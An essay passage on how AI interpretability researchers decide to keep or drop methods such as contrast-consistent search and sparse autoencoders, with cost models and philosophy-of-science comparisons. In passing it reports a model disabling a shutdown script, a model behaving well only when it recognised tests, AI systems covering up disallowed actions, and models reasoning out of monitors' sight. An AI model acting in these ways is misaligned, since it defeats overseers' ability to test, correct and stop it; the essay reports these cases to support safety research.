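Contrast-consistent search (CCS) addresses a similar worry by looking inside the model. A model might represent that a statement is false and still output it. If people don't know the truth, they can't supply the labels for an ordinary linear probe. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns et al., 2022) tried to replace those labels with the logical constraint that a statement and its negation can't both be true.

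CCS turns each question into a contrast pair, one version answered "Yes" and the other "No". It records the model's activations for both and adjusts them to remove the average difference between "Yes" and "No" texts, so that the probe can't simply detect the word. A linear probe then gives the two versions probabilities of being true, *p*⁺ and *p*⁻. Training minimizes the average of this loss over all pairs:

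L = [p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + [min(p⁺, p⁻)]²

The probe assigns one probability to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? Yes" and another to "Is Canberra the capital of Australia? No". The first term of the loss is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalizes indecision, because a probe could otherwise satisfy the first by answering 0.5 to everything.

| p⁺ ("Yes") | p⁻ ("No") | First term | Second term | Loss |
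|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.64 | 0.81 | 1.45 |
| 0.2 | 0.9 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 |

In the first row, the probe's outputs are correct and nearly consistent, and the loss is low. In the last row, they indicate that Canberra is not the capital, but the loss is exactly the same. So even after successful training, a researcher has to work out which end of the probe's scale means "true".

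In the early results, CCS was on average about four percentage points more accurate than asking the models directly, across six models and ten question-answering datasets.

### Why the loss could not identify knowledge

*Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) proved that the ambiguity goes far beyond which end means "true". For any yes-or-no property of the questions, such as whether a question mentions an animal, a probe can give *p*⁺ = 1 and *p*⁻ = 0 when the question has the property, and the reverse when it doesn't. The two probabilities always add up to 1 and the smaller is always 0, so the CCS loss is zero on every pair, even though the probe contains no information about which answers are true.

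They also proved that for any probe and any set of answers, some probe gives those answers with the same loss. In the table, swapping 0.9 and 0.2 reverses the answer about Canberra but leaves the loss at 0.05. Each question's two values can be swapped independently, so 100 questions have 2¹⁰⁰ possible sets of answers with equal loss. Only the correct set and its exact reverse are useful.

The proof shows that the loss does not favor knowledge over the other patterns that the probe can read. It does not show that CCS will fail on a given dataset. CCS uses a linear probe, which can't produce most of those sets of answers because it can only read patterns that the model's activations already contain in a suitable form. If CCS finds knowledge, it does so because knowledge happens to be prominent in the activations.

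Farquhar and colleagues therefore made other features of the text prominent. In one experiment, they added one of two irrelevant words, chosen at random, to each movie review, and the probe often learned which word was present instead of whether the review was positive. In another, they added a sentence giving a fictional character's opinion of the review, and the probe tended to learn the character's opinion. The second failure matters more for safety, because CCS was meant to separate what a model believes from what somebody says. Other unsupervised methods failed in the same way, so the experiments were evidence against more than the CCS loss.

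### Other objectives for the same aim

Laurito and colleagues (2024) tried to repair CCS in *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge*. They sorted the activations into clusters and adjusted each cluster separately, to remove prominent features that had nothing to do with the question. This can remove the effect of an irrelevant word, but it doesn't separate the model's own knowledge from a character's opinion.

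Wen and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, kept the aim of CCS but changed its objective. Their method, internal coherence maximization, searches for labels for a whole set of questions together. It gives a higher score to labels that the model can predict from one another and that don't contradict one another. This removes one weakness of CCS, which treats each question separately, so reversing one answer doesn't increase the loss. Under the new objective, reversing a single label usually lowers the score, because the other labels make it harder to predict.

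The change greatly improved the results. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (2026) reports that methods of this kind have matched training on the true labels. Wen and colleagues also tried predicting a blog author's gender, which models do far better than people. Using weak human labels on this task failed to bring out the models' full ability.

But labels can be coherent without being true. Wen and colleagues showed one limit of their own method with pairs of poems in which the "better" poem was always the one that mentioned the sun. The method did no better than guessing. A model has no reason to connect a poem's quality with the sun, so the right concept wasn't prominent enough. The method could also fail if a wrong concept is too prominent.

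*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (2026) tested that danger by adding distracting features to GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Most methods lost more than ten percentage points of accuracy when the distraction was sycophancy, meaning agreement with the user's view. Most stayed within five points of their usual accuracy when the distraction was punctuation, and within two when it was grammatical tense. The researchers suspect that sycophancy does more damage because it is more prominent in the model. Applying the cluster adjustment of Laurito and colleagues to some of the tests didn't change their conclusions.

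This resembles what Farquhar and colleagues had found with the fictional character's opinion. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* offers a theory that fits both the successes and the failures. The theory treats labels as coherent if they have a short description given what a model learned in pretraining. True labels often have such a description, but labels for what a user wants to hear may have one too.

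### What researchers could have known at the time

CCS had the deeper fault, although its first scores were better. It beat its baseline, while the arguments in the first debate experiments either had no effect on judges' accuracy or slightly reduced it. The details of the experiments and CCS's loss function were more useful evidence than these scores.

In the 2022 debate papers, quotes from the story helped judges but arguments didn't, and judges could consult the story themselves. Both facts suggested a test in which the judge depended on the debaters for evidence. The first paper also said that its result was "not strong evidence against the broad potential usefulness" of debate. Adding a second turn of debate didn't help either, which was a reason for more doubt, but it ruled out only one of several possible fixes.

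The obfuscated arguments problem, in which long arguments contain errors that neither debater can find, was already known. It doesn't explain why two 500-character arguments failed to help someone choose an answer, so it couldn't have settled whether to run another experiment on stories. It was, and still is, a better reason to doubt that success on stories would carry over to harder questions.

The decisive check on CCS needed no experiment. Anyone with the formula in December 2022 could have put an arbitrary feature into it and found a loss of zero. In terms of the earlier diagnostic checks, even an ideal version of the method, with the lowest possible loss, could be wrong about every other question, and more data, a larger model or better training wouldn't have changed that. The experiments with added words also took little effort, since they needed only a small change to an existing dataset.

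Dropping debate after 2022 would have saved a fair amount of work. Michael and colleagues took nearly a year to get from pilots to final results, and Khan and colleagues used more than a thousand hours of human judging. But if every group had dropped it, the field would have lost the evidence that debate can help judges who lack information, and probably the later finding that a critic can stop a model from learning to fool its judge. Debate isn't yet a finished way of supervising AI systems more capable than people, so the field would not have lost one.

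Researchers would have lost very little by dropping the CCS loss at the end of 2023, since the most successful later method didn't use it. But if they had dropped the whole approach of finding knowledge without labels, they would have missed methods that can match true labels on some tasks. Those methods still can't be trusted where a model strongly tends to agree with the user.

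## What it costs to keep a method alive, and to drop it

How much work a method deserves depends on the evidence about it and on what another year of one researcher's work would achieve there compared with elsewhere.

Suppose that *n* people working on method A produce 10√n units of value a year, and *n* people working on method B produce 6√n. A produces more than B with the same number of people, but in both methods each new person adds less than the one before. If 25 people work on A and four on B, one more person would add about 1.0 unit a year to A or 1.4 to B, so the next person should join B. The 29 people already working would produce the most with 21 on A and eight on B.

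Suppose a bad test result convinces everyone that A produces only 8√n. The best division becomes 19 people on A and 10 on B, so A should lose two people. Moving all 29 to B would cut the total value from about 54 to 32. These numbers are invented, and real research doesn't follow such a neat curve. Some methods may produce nothing until many people have worked on them for years, and much of the disagreement about interpretability comes from that possibility.

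### Accepting a method and pursuing it

In the 1970s, the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a theory, which means treating it as true, from pursuing it, which means working on it. He thought scientists could reasonably pursue a theory that had solved fewer problems than its rival if it was now solving them faster. Similarly, a researcher can work on SAEs without believing that their latents are the model's real concepts, or believe that linear probes work well but see little left to do on them.

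Laudan's test is only as good as the measure of progress it uses. In 2024, sparse autoencoders (SAEs) would have passed the test if progress were measured by reconstruction and sparsity scores, which the DeepMind team later regretted using.

The philosopher Imre Lakatos looked at how groups of scientists respond to failure over many years. In his account, a research programme has a core that its members hold fixed and surrounding assumptions that they change when a prediction fails. The programme is progressive if the changes lead to new predictions and some of these come true. It is degenerating if the changes only explain away past failures. By this standard, choosing SAE latents by their effect on the output was a progressive step, because a second team then chose latents the same way in new SAEs and got better steering. It would be degenerating if researchers just found a new excuse each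 time SAEs lost a comparison.

Lakatos accepted that a degenerating programme can recover. The philosopher Paul Feyerabend objected that Lakatos's standard therefore never requires anyone to abandon one. He argued that without a time limit people can always keep waiting, and that any time limit is arbitrary because the programme might have recovered the year after. Lakatos replied that people may stay with a degenerating programme if they are honest about its record, but that journals and funders may refuse to support them.

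Feyerabend was right that no deadline for dropping a method follows from the evidence alone. But Lakatos's reply suggests that a deadline can come from limited staff. A team with ten people and thirty reasonable projects has to leave most of them undone, and it doesn't need to prove that a method will never recover before replacing it with another project.

### What upkeep costs

Computing is the easiest cost to estimate. In a model with 40 layers and 4,096 activations per token at each layer, the activations for a billion tokens of text fill about 8 terabytes per layer at two bytes per number, or 330 terabytes for the whole model. An SAE with 131,072 latents has about 1.1 billion weights. Training 40 of them, one per layer, on those billion tokens would take one A100 processor about 24 days at 40% of its peak speed, not counting the time needed to run the model and collect the activations.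 Training SAEs of several sizes and sparsity levels for each layer would multiply that time.

The finished SAEs would take up only about 86 gigabytes, so storing old ones costs almost nothing. But each SAE fits only the model whose activations it learned to rebuild, so a team that wants SAEs for current models has to train new ones whenever the models change. Smith and colleagues called this up-front cost "major" and suggested looking for much cheaper ways to train SAEs of acceptable quality, since people who want a useful tool rather than an exact list of a model's concepts may accept some loss of quality. Shone and Dunlap avoid the training cost by reading neurons directly.

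Staff time is harder to quantify. In *Our Pivot To Pragmatic Interpretability*, a talk about the DeepMind team's change of direction, Nanda said the team had spent most of 2024 on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and that he hadn't learned much in the first half of the year.

A complicated method also creates extra work every time someone uses it. According to Google DeepMind's team, each layer of complexity adds another setting to tune, more code and more places for bugs. This matters most in products and on the largest models, where experiments are slow and expensive. The team also wrote that no one will use a method that is too complicated.

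The largest loss from keeping a method alive is often the other work people would have done, which doesn't appear in any budget. The DeepMind team's main example came from Anthropic. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic ran its usual alignment tests and found that the rate of misaligned behaviour had dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests, and it behaved well when it recognized one. When researchers subtracted a steering vector for awareness of being tested, the rate rose to about 8%. The best vector came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and SAEs did no better. In 2024, the DeepMind team would have expected SAEs to make it easier to steer on such an abstract concept.

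This is one case, chosen by people who were arguing for simpler methods. The vector might also have pushed the model directly towards misbehaviour, though the DeepMind team, which raised this possibility, thought it unlikely. Still, writing two prompts takes minutes, so the comparison shows how little work an alternative to a resource-intensive method can take.

### What it costs to start again

A team that drops a method and later wants it back has to recover skills, tools and trained models. The old software may no longer run, and with SAEs, for example, nobody will have trained any for the newest models. Skills may be the hardest to recover, because papers report the settings people used but often not which ones they had come to distrust. If Chanin and Garriga-Alonso are right, someone returning to SAEs with the usual 2024 settings might well make them too sparse.

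How much skill a team loses depends on what its members do next. The DeepMind team argued that interpretability researchers' skills transfer well to other work with a model's internals. If so, people who leave SAEs for probes and steering still know how to collect activations and how easily an experiment can mislead them. They could return to SAEs much sooner than people who had left interpretability.

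Parts of a method can also survive inside other methods. *Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* proposes training AI assistants to predict a model's behaviour from its activations and to answer people's questions about it. In one version, an encoder compresses the activations into a sparse set of concepts, and a separate decoder answers from those concepts alone. In this proposal, sparse features are useful because people can inspect them, whether or not the features solve superposition. A group that built such assistants would keep some of the skills and code that SAEs require, even if it never trained another SAE.

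### When staying ready is worth it

Staying ready means doing enough work on a method to be able to use a breakthrough quickly if one comes, perhaps from another group. Let *c* be the yearly cost of staying ready, *p* the chance of a breakthrough each year, and *S* what being ready would save when it came. Upkeep pays if

p × S > c

Suppose that staying ready takes one researcher-year per year and the chance of a breakthrough is 10% a year. A team will then spend, on average, ten researcher-years staying ready for each breakthrough, so doing this is worthwhile only if it saves more than ten researcher-years when the breakthrough comes.

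That condition is hard to meet. If a team that had dropped the method would need three researcher-years to make use of the breakthrough, and a team that had kept it up would need half a researcher-year, keeping it up saves only 2.5 researcher-years. The team should drop the method and accept that it may have to start again.

Delay can make upkeep worthwhile. Suppose the unprepared team would also be a year late, and a year's use of the revived method is worth eight researcher-years. Being ready then saves 10.5 researcher-years, just enough to justify the upkeep. Anyone who wants to keep a team on a neglected method should therefore explain why a late start would be so harmful. This can be a good argument for a safety method that people might need at short notice for a model that a company is about to release.

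A team can also keep only the part of its readiness that takes the least work. Suppose that saving the trained SAEs, some working code and frank notes takes 0.05 researcher-years per year, or about two and a half weeks, and preserves half of the original saving of 2.5 researcher-years. For each breakthrough, the team would put in 0.5 researcher-years on average and save 1.25. Full upkeep would take another 9.5 researcher-years to save the other 1.25. So a team can reasonably stop nearly all work on a method, but deleting the files and leaving no notes would be an overcorrection.

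### What cheap experiments change

AI agents can now do some of this work. In 2025, the DeepMind team counted it as progress that researchers had made some investigations systematic enough to hand over to agents. In 2026, Cammarata proposed running interpretability experiments "at agentic scale". With agents, it takes less work to stay ready to use a method, but it also takes less work to start again after dropping it, which reduces the benefit of having stayed ready.

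In the example, suppose agents cut upkeep from one researcher-year to 0.2 and a fresh start from three researcher-years to one. If a ready team still needs half a researcher-year, being ready saves only half a researcher-year, but upkeep now has to save at least two to be worthwhile, so the case for a permanent team is still weak.

Occasional retests limit how much a team loses by missing a breakthrough in a method it has dropped. Suppose the team loses two researcher-years of value for every year a breakthrough goes unnoticed. If it retests the method every year, it will notice a breakthrough about six months late on average. With a 10% yearly chance of a breakthrough, the expected loss is about 0.1 researcher-years per year. Retesting every five years raises the average delay to 2.5 years and the expected loss to about 0.5 researcher-years per year.

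| Cost of one retest | Total yearly cost, testing every year | Total yearly cost, testing every five years |
|---|---|---|
| 1 researcher-year | 1.10 | 0.70 |
| 0.05 researcher-years | 0.15 | 0.51 |

After dropping a method, a team should retest it every year if agents can do most of the work, but it is better to wait five years if a retest takes a whole researcher-year. Retesting works best if the team saves the original task, data and baselines when it drops the method, so that the retest doesn't become a new research project.

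Agents save people's time, but someone still has to pay for processors and storage, and an agent can misread its own results, as some did in the auditing experiments of Sheshadri and colleagues. Agents also speed up work on other methods. If every method takes a tenth as much work to study, one that was a poor use of time compared with the alternatives still is.

### Why DeepMind moved its effort

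The DeepMind team's decision in March 2025 to deprioritize sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was mostly a comparative judgement. Smith and colleagues thought the field's large investment in SAEs had made most sense when people hoped SAEs would transform the rest of interpretability. Since that now seemed unlikely, they speculated that the field was somewhat over-invested. They planned instead to compare models with one another, study models deliberately trained to deceive, and interpret models that reason at length before answering.

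In December, Google DeepMind's team again gave the size of the field's investment as its reason, and it also mentioned crowding. It said that fewer people had studied reasoning models, so a researcher could have a large impact on their interpretability much more easily than on SAEs. This is the same argument as in the example with methods A and B, and it can hold even if SAEs are better understood and more reliable.

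The team said it would return to SAEs if there were a promising new direction or progress on their core problems. These conditions are better than none, but they don't specify how much progress would count, on which task, or when the team would check. A firmer version might have been to test the best new SAE every six months and return if it matched the linear probe on the harmful-intent data.

The team also kept producing tools after the decision. On 22 December 2025, three weeks after publishing its new strategy, it announced Gemma Scope 2, the successor to its public SAE collection. Training SAEs once and sharing them saves other groups from having to train their own, so it can be worth doing even for a team that no longer thinks research on improving SAEs is the best use of its time.

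### Work tied to measurable tasks

The strategy, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, covered much more than SAEs. The team had given up its aim of almost completely reverse-engineering networks and would now work on problems that seemed to matter for making artificial general intelligence (AGI) go well. For each project, it would choose a "North Star", such as stopping future models from behaving differently when tested, and a "proxy task" that people can measure on today's models, such as suppressing this behaviour in a current model. A proxy task is good if success at it would convince the team that it had got closer to the North Star.

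The team would try the simplest methods first, including prompting, probes, steering and reading the chain of thought (the reasoning a model writes before its answer). In its example, Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it finished a set of math problems. The researchers read the model's chain of thought and suspected that two conflicting instructions had confused it. When they stated in the prompt that shutdown took priority, the model always complied, and they did not go on to use a more complicated method.

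The team would limit the time spent on exploratory work, aiming for a clear signal within two weeks. A researcher who reaches the limit without finding a proxy task can set a new limit, but should do so only once. Slower work, such as developing new architectures, should have a longer limit. These rules set a deadline, which Feyerabend said the evidence could not do. Two weeks is arbitrary, but it at least forces somebody to decide whether to continue.

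The team acknowledged that a proxy task can mislead. A lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now", could score perfectly on a benchmark but miss strategic deception. One commenter on the strategy had a similar worry about simple methods. Researchers can get today's models to reveal secrets by forcing an answer to begin with words such as "My secret plan is", but smarter models may learn to expect this. The commenter proposed testing methods on models that researchers had deliberately made aware of the trick. A team member replied that such artificial models are fine for testing one narrow prediction, but real models are better when they offer a good proxy. If the commenter is right, a simple method's success on a current model can make dropping the more complicated method seem safer than it is.

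### Whether deadlines screen out breakthroughs

Richard Ngo, an AI safety researcher, objected to the reasoning behind Google DeepMind's strategy. He thought focusing on impact, comparative advantage and work that produces results within ten years steers people away from important science, which often comes from open-ended curiosity. He asked readers to imagine Newton or Darwin trying to predict how their theories would change the world before inventing them, and considering only plans that would work within a decade. *In Defense of Curiosity* (Bau, 2025) also responded to the strategy, comparing the state of interpretability with the transformation of Venetian glassmaking in the seventeenth century.

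The DeepMind team had anticipated this objection and partly agreed with it. The team accepted that the most important insights might come from undirected work and that some of the field should do it, though its members disagreed about how much. But it expected that the field already had too much curiosity-driven work, because researchers enjoy it. It wrote that the hard part is working out which ideas are great, and that people can spend many months on the others.

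Newton and Darwin are weak evidence here, because people remember them for having succeeded, and nobody has a list of equally curious people whose ideas led nowhere. The choice to keep or drop a method depends on whether an early check can distinguish the two groups, and a calculation shows how accurate that check would have to be.

Suppose that one exploratory project in 100 leads to a breakthrough and that each takes 50 weeks to complete. Without a check, a team will spend 5,000 weeks on average for each breakthrough. Now let it check every project after two weeks, and suppose that 10% of the failures pass. The team spends 200 weeks on the first stage and about 475 on finishing the failures that passed. If *q* is the chance that a real breakthrough passes, the check helps when

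q / (675 + 48q) > 1 / 5,000

which means that *q* must be more than about 14%. So the check can discard most breakthroughs and still help, because the team saves enough time to try many more ideas. But if breakthroughs look exactly like failures after two weeks, *q* is 10% and the check does harm. The calculation also assumes that the team has plenty of other ideas of the same quality.

Ngo's objection is therefore strongest for work that shows no early signs at all. The DeepMind team's own statement describes a project that came close to this. Jack Lindsey's group at Anthropic spent a month or two on the question "What is the Assistant?" without a clear goal. The group eventually found a direction in the model's activations that seemed to represent the Assistant character, which suggested measurable tasks such as resisting jailbreaks. The DeepMind team thought the project might have gone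 nowhere if the researchers had looked for proxy tasks from the start. It attributed the group's success partly to good judgement and early access to new models, and doubted that most readers had the same advantages.

In the discussion, one participant replied to Ngo that the vast majority of progress comes from incremental work. Ngo clarified that he didn't think everyone would die without a deep theory of intelligence. He thought engineering could reduce the risk but relied too much on luck, and he trusted work to do good only when it aimed at something principled. Another commenter pointed out that curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that safety researchers now worry about. Better tests of a method won't resolve this part of the dispute, because it is about which research makes the world safer.

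### The case for full understanding

A few days after the DeepMind team published its strategy, Leo Gao's *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* (2025) defended the aim the team had given up. Gao, who works on interpretability at OpenAI but was writing for himself, gave two reasons to try to understand networks fully. First, understanding can distinguish between explanations that predict the same outward behaviour, for example when a model may be scheming. He compared this to using a proper debugger on a faulty program instead of printing a few values at a time. Second, AGI will probably look very different from current models, and people who know why an alignment method works are more likely to know when it will stop working.

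Gao also argued that this work can have good measures of progress. Researchers can replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their explanations and see how much its performance drops. They can also remove everything outside a circuit, which is the part of a network that supposedly produces some behaviour, and see whether the behaviour remains. He reported that a well-known circuit from 2022 contained more than two dozen attention heads with 64 channels each, or over 1,500 channels in total. His team could now explain behaviour of roughly similar complexity with about six channels and neurons. The comparison isn't exact, because his team trained new models to be easier to interpret, while the earlier researchers studied an existing one.

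This is real progress, but not yet the kind the DeepMind team asked for. The team wanted ambitious work judged by what it achieves on tasks, like any other method. According to Gao, every existing method scores zero on the strictest measures available, so researchers have to use weaker ones. He took this as a reason to value rigour more. It also means nobody can yet tell from these measures how far away a useful result is.

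One critic replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because a model contains more detail than any person could hold in mind and networks often compensate when researchers remove a part. The critic asked why Gao's goal shouldn't be called pragmatic if it was only to find explanations more reliable than today's. The critic still wanted most of these projects to continue, since they might lead to new abilities and were more likely to apply to future systems.

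The best argument for patience may be one supporter's point that simple methods find a warning signal and rely on it, which encourages models to hide it. A deeper understanding might be harder to evade and might let people correct the underlying cause. The supporter thought a project should count as promising if it could produce something useful after ten years of effort, perhaps with a great deal of AI labour, even if its current results looked very limited.

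The square-root curve from the earlier example would be misleading for a project that produces nothing until it has had 50 researcher-years of work. The next year of work will look worthless at every point before the end, so a team that considers only the next year will never finish. But a project that will never produce anything would look the same up to that point. Supporters can strengthen their case by naming intermediate results that would be unlikely if the project were hopeless. Gao's smaller circuits are one such result, and he suggested a harder one, a fully interpretable version of GPT-1, OpenAI's first GPT model.

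His argument supports the general aim more than it supports SAEs. He listed several routes to full understanding, including sparse circuits, decomposing a model's weights and a variant of SAEs. Someone who accepted everything he wrote could still put no effort into standard SAEs.

### Anthropic's priorities in 2026

A year later, Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own shift away from breaking models into components. Lindsey wrote that the team now focused more on research likely to help safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months, and on new ways of describing how models think.

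Lindsey's reasons included a growing need to investigate misbehaviour, after Claude and other AI systems had attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Another was that people may become less able to monitor models by reading what they write. Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI had reported that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

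These reasons for wanting other work sooner don't imply that the earlier methods had failed. Anthropic deprioritized a long-term research agenda, but its announcement isn't a second verdict against SAEs, which a team can still use for new purposes. Researchers in Anthropic's Fellows programme had still found them valuable in June.

The concern about monitoring also weakens one of the DeepMind team's arguments from 2025. In the shutdown example, reading the chain of thought was easy and made more complicated methods unnecessary. If models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, reading the chain of thought becomes less reliable, and methods that read activations become more valuable even if they haven't improved. This is a good reason to repeat the comparison on current models, particularly on tasks where the written reasoning leaves out what the investigator needs to know. It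 doesn't justify restoring the old level of SAE research, because probes and neurons benefit as well as SAEs.

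## How separate decisions add up to an overcorrection

A field can leave a method too quickly even when each team has good reasons to put less work into it. Suppose ten teams work on sparse autoencoders (SAEs) and the field would do best with three. All ten read the same results, correctly conclude that there are too many teams, and leave, so nobody remains. If each team had instead left independently with a 70% chance, three would have stayed on average, and all ten would have left only about 3% of the time. But teams that share evidence and ways of reasoning don't decide independently, so they are more likely to all leave together.

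This kind of mistake is fairly easy to correct, because a team that sees the others have stopped working on the method can return to it. A wrong belief about the method itself is harder to correct, because people who stop working on the method also stop producing the evidence that could change their minds.

### Zollman's model

In *The Communication Structure of Epistemic Communities* (2007), the philosopher Kevin Zollman studied this problem with a model from the economists Venkatesh Bala and Sanjeev Goyal. Each researcher in a group chooses between an old treatment, whose success rate everyone knows, and a new one that may be better or worse. Each starts with an estimate of the chance that the new treatment is better, tries it if that estimate is above 50%, and otherwise uses the old one. They then use Bayes's rule to update their estimates on their own results and those of the colleagues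 they are in touch with, and choose again. Results from the old treatment give them no information about the new one.

In Zollman's example of four researchers, the new treatment is better, but C and D, who try it, both get mildly discouraging results. Each result had a 40% chance if the new treatment is better and a 60% chance if it is worse, so each one multiplies the odds that the treatment is better by two-thirds.

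| Researcher | First estimate that the new treatment is better | First choice | Estimate after seeing both results |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 33% | Old | 18% |
| B | 49% | Old | 30% |
| C | 51% | New | 32% |
| D | 66% | New | 46% |

All four now prefer the old treatment, so they will gather no more evidence about the new one and the mistake is permanent. Two such results occur together 16% of the time, so this outcome is not rare. If D had seen only her own result, her estimate would have been about 56%. She would have tried the new treatment again and might have discovered the mistake.

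Zollman then simulated larger groups with different patterns of communication. In a cycle, each researcher hears from two neighbours. A wheel is a cycle with one member who is in touch with everybody, and in a complete network everybody hears from everybody. The cycle settled on the better treatment most often, followed by the wheel and then the complete network, but the cycle took much longer. When Zollman tested every possible network of three to six researchers, those with fewer links were again generally slower and more reliable. In groups of six where only one person was still using the new treatment, a complete network was almost three times as likely as the most reliable network to have nobody using it in the next round.

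The wheel is the closest of these to a field that follows one prominent team. Bala and Goyal had shown that adding a "royal family", a few members whom everyone watches, can mislead a group that would otherwise have found the truth. But in Zollman's simulations the wheel did better than the complete network, and inequality in the number of links did not predict success. The danger came from everyone seeing the same results at once, whether or not the source was famous. However, the model's researchers give the royal family's results no more weight than any others, while real researchers may well give extra weight to results from a prominent team.

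### What sharing does in a small example

Suppose an old method succeeds half the time and a new one 60% of the time. Researchers don't know the new method's success rate, and they will drop it if it succeeds in fewer than five of ten trials. If three groups rely on the same ten trials, all three will drop it about 17% of the time. If each group runs its own ten trials and ignores the others' results, all three will drop it only about 0.5% of the time (0.166³).

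This comparison exaggerates the harm of sharing, because three runs contain three times as much evidence as one. The groups could also pool their thirty trials and leave if fewer than fifteen succeed. The table includes this option and shows what happens if the new method is really worse than the old one.

| | One shared run of 10 | Three separate runs of 10 | One pool of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| New method succeeds 60% of the time: everyone leaves | 17% | 0.5% | 10% |
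| New method succeeds 40% of the time: at least one group stays | 37% | 75% | 18% |

Pooling lowers the risk from 17% to 10%, and the rest of the improvement comes from letting groups decide differently. However, there is a 42% chance that at least one of the three separate groups will abandon the better method. When the new method is worse, separate groups are also about four times as likely as pooled ones to still have someone working on it, so a field that never abandons a good method too early will spend a good deal of time on bad ones.

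### When communication stops being a problem

Zollman's effect depends on how hard it is to tell the two options apart. In his simulations, the old treatment worked 50% of the time and the new one 50.1%, and each researcher did 1,000 trials per round. *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* (Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor, 2017) reran the model with many other settings. In a group of ten, the cycle's lead over the complete network fell below two percentage points when the new treatment worked 51% of the time, and disappeared when it worked at least 52.5% of the time.

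The lead was also smaller in bigger groups. With 100 researchers and Zollman's original success rates, the complete network found the better treatment 99.12% of the time and needed 20 rounds on average. The cycle always found it but needed 1,977 rounds. Keeping researchers apart made a notable difference only when they had little evidence, because the group was small, each round had few trials or the treatments were nearly equal. The ten-trial example is one of these cases. If the groups shared a run of 100 trials instead, they would all abandon the better method less than 2% of the time.

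Rosenstock and her co-authors thought there were better remedies than hiding results from people. Some researchers can keep testing both options even when one looks worse, or the field can require more data before giving up on either. Both remedies let everyone use all the evidence. A later paper, *Maintaining Transient Diversity Is a General Principle for Improving Collective Problem Solving*, argues that many arrangements help groups by keeping several solutions under consideration until the group settles on one. These arrangements include sparse networks and people's reluctance to change their habits.

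Whether interpretability is in the dangerous range depends on what counts as a trial. Each experiment is roughly one trial of whether SAEs are useful at all, however many prompts it used, so the field had only a handful of partly overlapping trials in March 2025. But the 113 datasets that Kantamneni and colleagues used are plenty for judging the narrower question of whether SAEs help to classify text when labels are available, and sharing that result widely probably did little harm.

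### Kitcher's case for dividing the work

A field can divide its work badly even when its members agree on the evidence and read it correctly. In *The Division of Cognitive Labor* (1990), Philip Kitcher imagines a group of chemists trying to find the structure of a very important molecule. They can use X-ray photographs or build models by guesswork. They all agree that a chemist working alone has a better chance with the photographs, so they all use them, and they still haven't found the structure.

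He then asked how someone in charge of all *N* chemists should assign them. In one version of his answer, *n* people working on method 1 have a chance p₁(1 − e^(−kn)) of solving the problem. The number p₁ is the method's chance of success with unlimited effort, and *k* measures how quickly extra people help. Method 2 has the same form with p₂. If at most one of the methods can work, the best number to put on method 1 is

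n = (kN + ln p₁ − ln p₂) / 2k

Suppose there are 20 chemists, *k* is 0.1, and the methods' chances with unlimited effort are 60% and 30%. The formula assigns about 13 people to the better method and 7 to the weaker one, which gives the group a 59% chance of success. If all 20 choose the better method, the chance falls to 52%. The thirteenth person on the better method adds less than the first person on the weaker one, even though the weaker method is only half as promising.

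Under the same formula, a group of six does best by putting everyone on the better method. A small team can therefore be right to drop a method completely even if the whole field would be wrong to. Kitcher also considered methods that achieve little until enough people have joined. If each method needs the entire workforce to reach its potential, splitting the workforce is a mistake, so his argument doesn't justify keeping a few people on every neglected idea.

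Kitcher thought that reminding scientists they can work on a theory without believing it wouldn't solve the problem, because a scientist who cares only about personally finding the truth should usually still work on the better-supported theory. The reason to work on the less-supported one is that colleagues are already working on the other. As Zollman describes it, Kitcher's solution relies on ambition. If credit goes to whoever succeeds first, some scientists will prefer a less promising method with fewer competitors.

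### Did one study end the bacterial theory of ulcers?

Philosophers most often illustrate Zollman's effect with the history of peptic ulcers. Doctors had suspected since the nineteenth century that bacteria caused ulcers, but another theory was that stomach acid did. In 1954 the American gastroenterologist Eddy Palmer reported examining stomach tissue from 1,180 people, about a fifth of them healthy and the rest with stomach or bowel complaints. He found no bacteria living there and concluded that earlier sightings had been contamination.

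Palmer had not used a silver stain, which makes the spiral bacteria much easier to see, even though two researchers he cited, Freedberg and Barron, had warned that other stains were unsuitable. For the next few decades most doctors treated ulcers by reducing acid. A Greek doctor, John Lykoudis, began giving his patients antibiotics in 1958, apparently with success, but he couldn't get his results published and the authorities eventually fined him. Robin Warren saw the bacteria in 1979, and he and Barry Marshall later showed that *Helicobacter pylori* was the main cause of ulcers. They won a Nobel Prize for this in 2005.

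Few papers on the causes of peptic ulcers mentioned bacteria even in the decade before Palmer's study, which is usually said to have persuaded everyone to stop looking for them because it was so large and widely read. In *Rethinking the history of peptic ulcer disease*, Radomski, Šešelja and Naumann (2021) analysed 162 English-language papers on the subject, published from 1943 to 1953 and found through a medical database. Only four mentioned bacteria as a possible cause, and only one of those discussed the idea in any detail. The word "acid", or a word containing it, appeared in 145.

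So the bacterial theory had already lost nearly all its supporters. Radomski and colleagues suggest several reasons. Early researchers had blamed the wrong bacteria, and others couldn't reproduce their results. Surgeons had found that cutting the nerve that controls acid secretion relieved ulcers, and many doctors had come to believe in a stress-prone "ulcer personality". The search covered only papers in English and can't show when the decline began, but its results make Palmer's study look more like a confirmation of what most doctors already thought.

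Radomski and colleagues doubt that historians will find a better example. When a mistaken result spreads widely, more people can notice the mistake, and some of them usually stay with the rejected theory and start a controversy. The ulcer case still shows how long a field can go without correcting itself when almost nobody works on an idea, but it is poor evidence that too much communication caused the problem.

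### Perceptrons and the "official" history

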